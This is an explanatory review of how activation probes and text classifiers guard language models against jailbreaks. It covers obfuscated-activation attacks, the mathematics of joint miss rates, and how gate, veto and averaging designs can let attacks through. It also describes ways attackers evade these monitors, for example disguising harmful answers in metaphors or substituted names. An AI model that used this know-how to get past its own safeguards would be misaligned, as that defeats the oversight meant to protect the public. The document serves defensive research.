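# Obfuscated-activation attacks and the joint failure of activation probes and text classifiers

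## What probes and text classifiers observe

An obfuscated-activation attack is an input that makes a language model write harmful text while the model's internal activity looks harmless to an activation probe, a small classifier trained to recognise harm from that activity. Companies that offer language models to the public run probes alongside text classifiers, which are separate models that read the conversation and score it for harm. They need these safeguards because training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not work well enough, and people keep finding jailbreaks, inputs that get an answer the model should have refused. The companies hope that each safeguard will catch what the other misses. Whether a text classifier can catch an input that has already defeated the probe depends first on what each safeguard observes.

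AI companies have only recently begun using probes outside research. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the research behind the probes that Google DeepMind runs on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company first used activation classifiers for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6, in addition to trained refusals, other classifiers and after-the-fact detection. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a probe checks every exchange and a text classifier checks some of them.

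### From prompt to response

The protected model is the model that answers the user and that the safeguards surround. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, is a convenient example because its internals are public. It has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens (Ji, 2025, *Gemma explained*). The largest version has 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 62 layers. It first looks up each token of a prompt in a table to get the token's embedding, a vector (or list) of 5,376 numbers. Each layer then revises the vector, and the revised vectors are the activations. A prompt of 1,000 tokens produces 62,000 of these vectors, or about 333 million numbers, before the model starts its answer.

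In text, each layer updates a token's activation with information from earlier tokens but never from later ones. A single activation therefore carries context in compressed form, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out. This means a probe can respond to more than the word itself. For example, the token "mix" starts from the same embedding in a cake recipe and in instructions for a nerve agent, but ends up with different activations.

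To write a response, the model uses the activations at the last token to pick the next token, adds that token to the text, and runs it through all the layers before picking again. Each token in the response therefore has its own set of activations.

Suppose a user pastes in a long, otherwise harmless document that contains a request for help with a weapon, and the model complies. An input classifier reads the prompt as text and can block it before the model starts writing. A probe works one step later, reading the activations, which are the vectors the protected model computes as it processes the prompt. As the model writes its answer, the probe can keep reading activations token by token, while an output classifier reads the words. The user can see the prompt and the answer, but only whoever runs the model has access to the activations.

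Designers disagree about whether a probe should cover only the prompt or the response as well. Kramár and colleagues scored prompts only. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, did the same, partly because prompts make up the vast majority of the tokens that a deployed model processes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built a system that keeps scoring as the model generates its response. The choice matters because a probe that stops at the end of the prompt produces its final score before any harmful answer exists.

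### How a probe turns activations into a score

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and squeezes the result into a value between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the activation, w the list of weights, b the bias, and σ the sigmoid function. A raw score z of 0 gives p = 0.5, a score of 4 gives 0.98, and a score of −3 gives 0.05. The output p serves as an estimate of how likely the text is to be harmful.

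The weights come from labelled examples. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues ran about 70,000 synthetic prompts through a model, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons, and fitted the weights so that the scores matched the labels. A rough probe can need far less data. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, built one from ten labelled pairs of texts by averaging the activations of each group and subtracting one average from the other. With either method, w is a direction in a space of thousands of dimensions, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. Some probes read a single layer near the middle of the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues joined the activations of all layers into one long vector, and found that their probe let through more attacks when it used fewer layers.

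All of this yields one score per token, while a safeguard has to decide about a whole prompt or a whole exchange. The rule that turns many token scores into one is called pooling. Write z₁, z₂, …, zₙ for the raw scores of a text of n tokens. Three rules come up again and again:

- **Mean:** (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) / n.
- **Exponential moving average (EMA):** mₜ = α·zₜ + (1 − α)·mₜ₋₁, starting from m₀ = 0. The final score is the highest value that m reaches anywhere in the text. Both the Google DeepMind and the earlier Anthropic work set α to 0.5, so that each new token counts for half and everything before it for the other half.
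- **Maximum:** the single highest zₜ.

With a linear probe, averaging the activations and scoring the result gives the same mean score as scoring every token and averaging the raw scores. The EMA is computed slightly differently across papers, as Kramár and colleagues average raw scores, while Cunningham, Peng and colleagues average the scores after the sigmoid. The example below averages raw scores and applies the sigmoid at the end.

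Suppose every harmless token scores −3, every harmful token scores +4, and the probe flags a text when the final value after the sigmoid exceeds 0.9. If a harmful passage of 20 tokens ends a message of 25, the mean is (5 × −3 + 20 × 4) / 25 = 2.6, or 0.93 after the sigmoid, and the probe flags the message. If the same passage ends a document of 1,000 tokens, the mean drops to (980 × −3 + 20 × 4) / 1,000 = −2.86, or 0.05 after the sigmoid, and the probe misses the passage. The maximum is 4 in both cases, so a probe that uses it flags both. The EMA is near −3 when the passage begins and rises to 0.5, 2.25 and 3.1 over the first three harmful tokens, so it crosses the threshold at the second.

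| Text | Mean | EMA | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens, 20 of them harmful | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 tokens, 20 of them harmful | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 harmless tokens, one of which scores +4 by mistake | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.98 |

The last row shows the drawback of using the maximum score. One token with a mistakenly high score is enough to flag a harmless document, and a long document contains many tokens that could score high by mistake. The EMA flags a document only after a short run of high scores, so a single spike doesn't trigger it. It also suits a response that is still being written, because the probe has to store only one number between tokens.

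Real long prompts give much the same results as the toy ones. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts, then tested them on harmful cyber requests placed in very large amounts of code; the harmless prompts built for comparison averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The linear probe missed 99.13% of the attacks with mean pooling and 1.73% with the EMA. But the EMA also raised the false alarm rate from 0.5% to 13.55% on the long harmless prompts and from 8.2% to 75.41% on harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity, which would make the probe unusable on its own for such conversations.

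The mean can work well, though. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used probes to detect conversations in which a lot was at stake for someone, a property that often depends on the whole conversation. The mean did nearly as well as the best rule they tried, attention pooling, in which the probe learns from the training data how much weight to give each token. A probe that read only the last token did consistently badly.

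### What a text classifier reads

A text classifier is usually also a language model, fine-tuned to judge text for harm. It shares no layers or activations with the protected model, so it can be smaller, come from another company, or stay in place when the protected model changes. A probe lacks this flexibility because its weights fit only the model it was trained on.

An input classifier reads the prompt, an output classifier reads the response, and an exchange classifier reads the response together with the prompt that produced it. Anthropic's earlier safeguards used the first two together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that some prompts did not look like harmful requests until the model had begun to answer them, and that some responses looked innocent unless they were read next to the prompt. An exchange classifier catches some of both. It first checks the prompt alone, then rechecks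 the conversation after each batch of response tokens, and a flag at any point stops the rest of the answer. The team did not have to train a new model, because the existing input classifier worked well enough when they gave it the whole exchange.

A text classifier's performance can depend on whether it receives a text as a prompt or as a response. Sadhu and colleagues gave four guard models (another name for text classifiers of this kind) the same cases in the prompt slot and in the response slot, and all four did better with the text in the response slot. WildGuard's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen violation above a randomly chosen harmless case, rose from 0.785 to 0.875, where guessing gives 0.5. The cases concerned breaches of written rules such as data-protection law, so the effect sizes may not carry over to jailbreaks. A report that a text classifier missed an attack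 can therefore mean different things, depending on which text the classifier had and in what role.

### Thresholds, errors and success rates

Probes and text classifiers both produce a score, and an operator picks the threshold above which an input is flagged. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also stops more harmless users. Recall is the share of harmful inputs flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs flagged. Neither number means much alone, because a classifier that flags everything has perfect recall.

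In deployment, the false-positive rate has to be very low because nearly all traffic is harmless. A rate of 1% interrupts 10,000 of every million harmless exchanges. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set most of their classifiers so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. At such strict settings, detectors that look good on average can miss a lot. In tests by McKenzie and colleagues, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-positive rate of 1%, and the best text monitor caught 55%. The team concluded that neither probes nor most text monitors could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. The threshold can be much looser if a flag only sends the exchange to a second, more careful classifier.

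The attack success rate is the share of attempts that get past the safeguards and yield a harmful answer. It differs from the share that a classifier misses, because the protected model may still refuse or answer with nonsense. Another language model usually decides which answers count as harmful, and the method of judging greatly affects the measured rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged harmful requests several times gave a success rate of 100% when the check only looked for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model graded the content of the answers, and 42% when people read them informally. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) explains that every harmless answer a grader wrongly marks as harmful adds to the measured success rate.

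The choice of requests can also make success rates misleading. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) criticises an earlier evaluation that reported success above 80% for a category of political requests, arguing that many of them were not harmful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues graded the complete response but counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged it at any point, and they note that this may make attacks look less successful than they were. For all these reasons, success rates from different studies are hard to compare. Comparing two safeguards on the same attempts with the same grader is more reliable.

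### What each safeguard costs

The protected model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds only one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculated that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B uses about 377,000 operations per token. For a small text classifier, the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, they counted two operations per parameter, or about 8 billion per token.

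The first figure is somewhat too low. It assumes 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each, but Ji's printed specification lists 62 layers of 5,376, for which the same formula gives about 667,000. The second figure is right, since the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists about 3.9 billion parameters for the part of the small model that handles text. The probe therefore uses about 12,000 times less compute than the classifier, not 21,000 times less, though the correction makes no practical difference. McKenzie and colleagues, whose probe read a single layer, estimated that it used about a million times less.

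Text classifiers also add much more computation than probes relative to the protected model. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the older pair of text classifiers added 23.7% to the model's computation, while the newer system adds about 1%, even though it still includes a text classifier. The saving comes largely from using the probe to decide which exchanges the classifier reads. OpenAI uses a similar order when it monitors its own training runs. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), activation classifiers run on every token that a model produces and pass anything suspicious to slower and more expensive automated investigators. Operators therefore have an incentive to run the probe first, but an attacker who can fool it may never face the later checks.

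### Obfuscated activations

A probe takes little extra compute because it uses activations the protected model has already computed. This also makes it vulnerable, because those activations are its only input and the attacker determines them by choosing the model's input. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that probes might be less robust than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because they belong to the model under attack. Their tests could not settle this because the people who wrote the jailbreaks were attacking other safeguards and did not know about the probes.

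A linear probe on one layer of Gemma 3 27B reduces 5,376 numbers to a single score, so two very different activations get the same score if they lie equally far along the direction w. In the training examples, activations lay far along w when the model was writing something harmful. The probe relies on that pattern continuing, but the formula for the score doesn't guarantee it. Obfuscated activations score as harmless even though the model is producing harmful text. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, found that attacks that produce obfuscated activations could reduce the recall of harmfulness probes from 100% to 0% while 90% of the jailbreaks still succeeded.

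That recall is for the probe and doesn't show how a classifier reading the text would have done. A user of a hosted model can only send text, which becomes tokens and then rows of the embedding table. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can feed in vectors directly. Those vectors need not match any token, so a classifier may have no text to read. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured the gaps between token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a very small language model. For each token, it found the nearest other token and recorded the largest difference in any one coordinate. The typical difference was 0.106 and the smallest was 0.030, which is thirty times the 0.001 shift the study used for its disturbed inputs.

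An input classifier has no text to read when the attack is supplied as embedding vectors. Converting each vector back to the nearest token does not reliably help, because *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) found that changes to embeddings could substantially alter a model's internal representations without changing the nearest tokens. The classifier would then receive the original wording without the attack. An exchange classifier loses the input half of its material in the same way. The response still consists of ordinary tokens, so an output classifier can read it as usual.

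Raw-embedding attacks are mainly of interest as a worst case. Every text prompt is also a sequence of embeddings, so an attacker who can use any vectors has strictly more freedom than one limited to text. That attacker also needs a copy of the model, and anyone with a copy can run it without the safeguards. Researchers commonly assume that attackers of deployed systems lack such access. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a defence against malicious instructions hidden in the documents that AI agents read, makes that assumption about anyone who attacks the finished model. A failure rate measured with raw embeddings is therefore better evidence of how vulnerable a probe is in the worst case than of what the customers of a hosted model could do to it.

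When an attack arrives as text, each safeguard receives its full input. The probe gets activations that look harmless, while the text classifier gets a readable prompt and response and doesn't use the activations. The two may still have more in common than their inputs suggest. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained their probe on labels produced by a text classifier. Sadhu and colleagues deleted or swapped the written rule that a case was supposed to break, and the accuracy of every guard model and probe they tested stayed the same. But neither result explains how deceiving one detector would deceive the other, or why a text classifier would miss a plainly harmful response because a probe did.

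## How joint failure is calculated, and why wiring matters

People usually justify running a probe and a text classifier together by multiplying their miss rates. If each misses one attack in ten, both should miss the same attack only once in a hundred. This calculation holds only if the two sets of misses are unrelated and the system blocks an input whenever either safeguard flags it. In real systems, the misses can be related without anyone intending it, and designers may deliberately choose a different blocking rule.

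### The joint bypass rate

The joint bypass rate, J, is the share of attacked inputs that both the probe and the text classifier miss. Measuring it requires running both safeguards on every input in the set. For each input, A is 1 if the probe misses it and 0 if the probe flags it, and B is defined the same way for the classifier. The probe's miss rate is p₁ and the classifier's is p₂. The product of A and B is 1 only when both miss, so its average over the set is J.

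The covariance of A and B is J − p₁p₂. Their correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which for yes-or-no variables are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Rearranging gives:

J = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) uses this identity to show that the argument for stacking assumes ρ is 0, which makes the second term vanish and the rates multiply. The mathematics doesn't guarantee this, and a modest correlation matters a lot when both safeguards are good. If each misses 10% and ρ is 0.3, they jointly miss 3.7%, nearly four times the 1% that multiplication predicts.

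J also has limits that hold for any correlation. Both safeguards can't miss an input more often than the better one misses alone. And if the two miss rates add up to more than 100%, some of the misses have to overlap. So:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured joint failure in a related setting, safeguards that check what an AI agent is about to do. Yang tested a set of pattern-matching rules and four language-model judges on 560 actions that should have been blocked. The rules missed 13.4% and one judge missed 10.5%. Multiplying those rates gives an expected joint miss rate of 1.4%, and the actual rate was 1.3%. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, the expected joint rate was 1.1%, but the actual rate was 5.2%, a ρ of about 0.43. Neither pair closely resembles a probe and a text classifier, so these results don't settle whether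 a probe's and a classifier's misses would be close to independent or correlated.

Suppose 1,000 attacked inputs arrive, the probe misses 900 of them, and the text classifier would miss 100 if it saw them all. If the misses are independent, 0.9 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 90 inputs get past both safeguards. Without that assumption, the number can be anywhere from 0 to 100.

The correlation is easy to misread in a case like this. When the miss rates differ, ρ can't reach 1. Yang gives the highest possible value, where p₁ now stands for the smaller rate and p₂ for the larger:

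ρ_max = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

With miss rates of 0.1 for the classifier and 0.9 for the probe, the maximum correlation is only 0.11. At that value, every attack the classifier misses also gets past the probe, though a reader would probably take a correlation of 0.11 to mean that the two are almost independent. Yang therefore reports each correlation next to its maximum.

Yang also converts joint miss rates into "multiplication-equivalent layers", the number of independent layers that would produce the same joint miss rate if each had the geometric mean of the safeguards' measured miss rates. Two independent safeguards count as 2. In the example, two safeguards whose misses overlap completely would still count as 1.91, so this number should also be reported with its minimum.

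For obfuscated activations, the most important case is a probe that misses every attack. Bailey and colleagues reduced the recall of some probes to zero, which makes the probe's miss rate 1. Both limits on J then equal the classifier's miss rate on the same inputs, so J does too. The correlation is undefined because the probe's output is the same for every input. The classifier's miss rate on ordinary jailbreaks may be a poor estimate of J, since the attack that defeated the probe may also have changed the text.

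### Veto, gate and average

The joint bypass rate is the share of attacks that get through a parallel veto, where both safeguards see every input and either can block it. Alotaibi and Ahmed call this rule a unanimity veto because an attack succeeds only if every safeguard lets it through. In the example, 90 attacks get through if the safeguards' misses are independent, and at most 100 get through if they are not.

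With a gate, the text classifier receives only the inputs that the probe has flagged. The 900 attacks that the probe missed get through unchecked. The classifier checks the other 100 and, if its misses are independent of the probe's, wrongly releases 10 of them, so 910 get through in total. In general, the share that gets through is p₁ + p₂ − J.

Averaging combines the two scores before the system decides anything. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues do this with raw scores, before the sigmoid:

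z = α · z_probe + (1 − α) · z_classifier

With equal weights and a threshold of zero, the system flags an input only if the two scores add up to more than zero. A probe score of −3 cancels any classifier score up to +3. A raw score of +3 is 0.95 after the sigmoid, so the system can miss an attack even when the classifier assigns it a 95% probability of harm. A linear probe's raw score has no fixed minimum, so a lower probe score could cancel an even higher classifier score.

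The number of attacks that get past an averaged score depends on the scores themselves, so the miss counts give only a range. If the probe, the classifier and the average all use a threshold of zero, the average passes every input that both detectors miss and flags every input that both flag. The number of attacks that get through then lies between the veto's number and the gate's.

| Attacks that get through, out of 1,000 | Every classifier miss is also a probe miss | Independent misses | No attack beats both |
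|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Parallel veto | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Gate | 900 | 910 | 1,000 |
| Equal average, all thresholds zero | 100 to 900 | 90 to 910 | 0 to 1,000 |

The gate's row shows the opposite trend from the veto's. A low correlation between the probe and the classifier helps a veto but slightly hurts a gate. A veto works best when the probe catches the inputs that the classifier misses. A gate does worst in that case, because the classifier releases the attacks that the probe flagged.

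Operators use gates anyway because they need less compute and cause fewer false alarms. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate a gate's compute as that of the first stage plus f times that of the second, where f is the share of harmless inputs that the first stage sends on. In their illustrative figures, a probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the protected model, and a large classifier uses 25%. If the probe sends on 10% of harmless inputs, the gate uses 2.6% in total. If each safeguard flags 1% of harmless inputs and their mistakes are independent, a veto stops 1.99% of those inputs, while a gate stops 0.01%.

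This leaves room to make the probe much more sensitive. If a lower threshold cut its misses from 900 to 50, and those misses were independent of the classifier's, the gate in the example would let through 145 attacks. But a lower threshold helps only with attacks that score just below the old one. An attack that pushes the score far into the harmless range still gets through.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a gate could slightly outperform its strongest classifier used alone. They think this was because the errors were uncorrelated, as the first stage screened out many more would-be false alarms than real attacks. They warn that the gain, measured on a fixed set of examples, may disappear if attackers can easily find inputs that don't trigger the first stage. Kramár and colleagues trace the general design to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, in which a low-compute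 layer quickly rejected most of the negative examples. Object detectors don't normally face attackers who design images to get past that layer.

Averaging also has an advantage, because it can combine two weak signals. Suppose a veto uses a threshold of 2 for each safeguard, and an equal average uses a threshold of 1. An attack that scores 1.5 on both gets past the veto, but the average catches it. An attack that scores −3 on the probe and 4 on the classifier has an average of 0.5 and gets through, while the veto blocks it. One would expect the first pattern from an attack that is merely hard to recognise, and the second from an attack aimed at the probe. Anthropic's production system combines a gate with a weighted average, so a low probe score can make detection less likely at both steps.

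### Why separate detectors miss the same inputs

Engineers encountered the multiplication argument long before anyone applied it to language models. In the 1970s and 1980s, they hoped to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write programs to the same specification and taking a vote among the outputs. Knight and Leveson (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. They concluded that any analysis of the method's reliability has to include dependent errors.

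Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why programs can fail together even if the teams never speak to each other. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the share of all programs the teams might have written that fail on input x. Two programs picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

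J = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the joint failure rate that multiplication predicts. The variance can't be negative, so in this model the average rate of joint failure is never below the prediction, and matches it only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought equal difficulty was unlikely in most applications.

They illustrate the point with two coins, tossed together under one of two conditions chosen with equal probability. Each coin has a 0.4 chance of tails under one condition and a 0.6 chance under the other. Each coin therefore comes up tails half the time overall, and multiplying those rates gives a 0.25 probability of two tails. The actual probability is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, even though neither coin affects the other.

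The gap can be much larger for detectors. Suppose half of all attacks are obvious and each of two detectors misses 2% of them, while the other half are subtle and each misses 18%. Each detector misses 10% overall. If their misses are independent within each half, both miss the same attack 1.64% of the time, instead of the 1% given by multiplying their overall miss rates. A positive correlation therefore doesn't prove that two detectors share a flaw, because the same attacks may be hard for both to detect. Yang's estimates of how much of the overlap between language-model judges came from difficulty ranged from 31.8% to 61.8%, depending on how difficulty and misses were defined.

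Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs developed by different methods. They showed that such programs can in theory do better than independent ones, because what is hard for one method may be easy for another. This would happen in the example if the first detector missed 2% of one half of the attacks and 18% of the other, and the second detector did the reverse. Each would still miss 10% overall, but only 0.36% of attacks would get past both.

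The best theoretical argument for pairing a probe with a text classifier is that an attack can make activations look harmless without making the words any harder to judge. Only measurement can show whether an attack's difficulty for the probe is unrelated to its difficulty for the classifier.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the theory to intrusion detectors, programs that look for attacks on computer networks. Let θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) be the chances that detectors A and B miss attack x, and let Q_A and Q_B be the averages of these chances over all the attacks that arrive. If the detectors are independent on any one particular attack, then:

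J = Q_A · Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive when attacks that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. Littlewood and Strigini report that in some software experiments the covariance was far larger than the product before it.

In practice nobody can know θ for every possible attack, so they recommend measuring detectors by type of attack. These measurements also give an upper limit on the joint miss rate. The limit is the better detector's miss rate on each type, averaged according to how common each type is.

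Suppose 90% of attacks are ordinary jailbreaks, of which the probe misses 5% and the text classifier misses 10%. The other 10% are obfuscated-activation attacks, of which the probe misses all and the classifier misses 10%. The joint miss rate can be at most 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 10% = 5.5%. If the two detectors' misses are independent within each attack type, the joint miss rate is 1.45%.

### When attackers choose the inputs

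The 1.45% joint miss rate depends on the mix of attacks. If every attacker switches to obfuscated activations, it rises to 10%, almost seven times as high. Neither safeguard changes, and the covariance is zero before and after the switch, so independence alone doesn't keep the joint miss rate low.

The analogy with chance faults doesn't extend to attackers, who pick inputs to cause failures. Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution, which is reasonable for many kinds of software because nobody is picking the inputs to make it fail. Littlewood and Strigini note that attackers control the mix of attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed go further, observing that an opponent who can see what the safeguards have in common will change the quantity someone is trying to estimate.

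Littlewood and Strigini still defend using probability in security. An attacker may act deliberately, but the defender doesn't know what the attacker will do next, and probability can represent that uncertainty. They add that the first successful attack of a new kind differs from later ones, because intruders may exploit a newly found hole intensively until someone fixes it.

Their example of the thirteen root servers of the internet's domain name system shows how much the value of redundancy depends on the threat. Floods and hardware faults at different sites are nearly independent, so they are very unlikely to disable all thirteen servers. An attacker who has to guess a different password for each server needs about thirteen times the effort. But if all the servers share a defect that opens a back door, an attacker who has broken into one can break into the rest with little extra work.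 The attacker might need only one server if damage there can corrupt the whole set without being noticed.

A similar problem affects any correlation measured on a collection of jailbreaks. The joint miss rate is an average over the collection, but an attacker needs only one input that works. In the example with 1,000 attacked inputs, the misses were independent and 90 attacks got past both safeguards. An attacker who learns which 90 worked can send only those and get past both every time, at least until the operator changes something.

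Finding no joint misses in 1,000 collected attacks would show with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below about 0.3% for attacks drawn from the same source, but it would set no such limit for attacks from other sources. Even at a joint miss rate of 0.1%, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success.

Miss rates can vary widely even without an attacker. Yang's pattern-matching rules missed 6.1% of the harmful actions in a collection that developers had already used to fill gaps in the rules, and 52.9% in a collection from a domain the rules were not written for. Yang therefore describes all the correlations in the study as facts about particular collections and makes no claim about the worst case.

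### Three meanings of failing together

Researchers can mean different things when they report that two safeguards fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities, each of which answers a different question:

- **Shared vulnerability of behaviours.** A behaviour here is a harmful request, such as a request for instructions for a particular weapon. The attacker adapts one prompt to the first safeguard and another to the second. The question is whether the same requests succeed against both.
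- **Failure on the same input.** Both safeguards judge an identical prompt. The question is how often both miss it, which is the joint bypass rate in the formula.
- **Success against the assembled stack.** The attacker faces the complete system, with all safeguards running together as deployed. The question is how often the attacker gets a harmful answer.

The shared vulnerability of behaviours is easy to confuse with safeguards failing on the same inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed admit that an earlier version of their work measured the former but described it as the latter.

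A probe and a text classifier can have high shared vulnerability without failing on the same input. Suppose an attacker gets ten harmful requests past the probe, and the same ten past the classifier, but uses different prompts for each. The shared vulnerability is complete, yet each monitor might catch every prompt that got past the other, so none of them would get past both.

The reverse can also happen, because attackers don't find every prompt that would work. Attempts against the probe might succeed only on requests one to five, and attempts against the classifier only on requests six to ten. But the prompts that beat the probe might also get past the classifier if someone tried them, even though the attempts aimed at the classifier failed on requests one to five.

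Success against the assembled stack is a separate measure. An attacker who works against the complete system may find a prompt that beats both safeguards, even if no prompt aimed at a single safeguard does. Conversely, a prompt that beats two safeguards tested side by side may fail against the stack if one safeguard rewrites the prompt before the other sees it. Probes and text classifiers don't change the prompt, so a prompt that beats both also beats a plain veto built from them. For this pair, tests on shared inputs can therefore reveal a weakness in the veto but can't rule one out.

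An assembled stack can fail more often than its safeguards' shared vulnerability predicts. If attackers always found a winning prompt when one existed, shared vulnerability would be an upper limit for a plain veto, because any prompt that beats the veto also beats each of its safeguards. But real attackers can miss such prompts, so a failed attempt against one safeguard doesn't prove that it was unbeatable. Some stacks also aren't plain vetoes, because they include parts that change the prompt or the way the model answers. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, the assembled stack let through more attacks than shared vulnerability predicted wherever the test was precise enough to tell, and they attribute the difference to interactions between the safeguards.

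### The image-detector precedent

Computer-vision researchers had already seen combined detectors fail together. Small, often imperceptible changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it, and several teams had built detectors for such images. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, combined three of these detectors. One read the image, one read the network's inner layers, and one read its final hidden layer. The system rejected an image if any detector flagged it, which makes it a parallel veto with one external and two internal safeguards.

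The team assumed an attacker who knew everything about the network and the detectors. They measured how much the attacker had to change an image by taking the square root of the sum of the squared changes in its pixel values, which were on a scale from 0 to 1. Fooling the network alone took an average change of 0.11. Fooling the network and all three detectors took 0.18, which was still too small to see.

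He and colleagues also made altered images that fooled one detector and checked how often they fooled the others:

| Altered images aimed at | Also fooled the image reader | Also fooled the inner-layer reader | Also fooled the final-layer reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image reader | – | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer reader | 51% | – | 92% |
| Final-layer reader | 21% | 18% | – |

Images aimed at the other two detectors often fooled the final-layer reader, but images aimed at the final-layer reader rarely fooled the other two. The image reader caught 79% of those images and the inner-layer reader caught 82%, so someone who tested only on them might have concluded that the combination was strong. Yet an attack on all three detectors at once still succeeded with an invisible change to the image. He et al. suggest that the overlap in the table helps explain why combining the detectors added so little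 protection.

The precedent applies only partly to language models. All three detectors were already known to be weak individually, which may not be true of a good text classifier. Pixel values can also change slightly without altering what a person sees, whereas changing a word is visible and may change the meaning. Most importantly, the image detectors looked for signs of tampering, but a text classifier looks for harmful content, which a successful jailbreak has to produce.

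### Whether a readable harmful answer must be caught

A serious objection to worrying about joint failure is that the attack must still produce harmful content. An attacker who wants instructions for a weapon needs an answer that a person can read and use. Obfuscated activations may hide the harm from the probe, but they don't remove it from the answer. If a person can recognise the answer as dangerous, a good text classifier should be able to as well, even if the probe missed it.

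The objection is sound if the classifier receives the answer, classifies it correctly, and can block it. A veto with an output or exchange classifier meets the first and third conditions. An input classifier fails the first because it never receives the answer. A gate also fails it when the probe misses the attack, because nothing is then passed to the classifier. With averaging, the classifier may correctly score the answer as harmful, but a very low probe score can cancel out that score.

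It is harder to guarantee that a classifier judges the text correctly, because some answers look innocent without the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that attackers could get a model to answer in metaphors or replace sensitive names with harmless ones, and an attacker who knows the code can still use the information. An exchange classifier also receives the prompt that set up the code, but the attacker writes that prompt and so controls part of the classifier's input.

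Disguising the answer makes the model less accurate. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while applying two attacks that disguised both the request and the answer. The model's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. An attacker who has to get past a text classifier may therefore get worse instructions than one who only has to fool a probe.

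The large difference between the two scores worried the team because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's accuracy less. Neither attack used a code that makes sense only alongside the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy a model loses with this kind of disguise, which is the hardest for an output classifier to detect.

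## Tests on fixed collections of jailbreaks

The easiest way to find out whether a probe and a text classifier miss the same attacks is to run both on existing jailbreaks. Anthropic has published two studies of this kind and Google DeepMind one. In all three, some combination of the two detectors did better than either alone, which suggests that they make different errors. But none reports the joint bypass rate, and a combination can do better for reasons that have little to do with that rate.

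### A probe against two text classifiers

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They tested a probe that read the activations of every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, the protected model, alongside two exchange classifiers, a small one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and an extra-small one about a third of that size. They set every threshold so that the system would refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

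The attacks were about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges in which people tried to get a model to give dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All came from red-teamers whose work had never been used to train a classifier.

Attacks succeeded against the probe about 1.4% of the time. It did better than the extra-small classifier and nearly as well as the small one, although it uses negligible compute compared with either. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests, even though refusal rates on ordinary chat were equal.

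If the rate covers all 7,000 exchanges, 1.4% is about 100 successful attacks, and a difference of half a percentage point between two systems would be 35 exchanges. Red-teamers tend to reuse an approach that works, so a few people's habits could produce a gap of that size. Because the 1.4% is an attack success rate, it can't directly replace p₁, the probe's miss rate, in the formula for joint failure.

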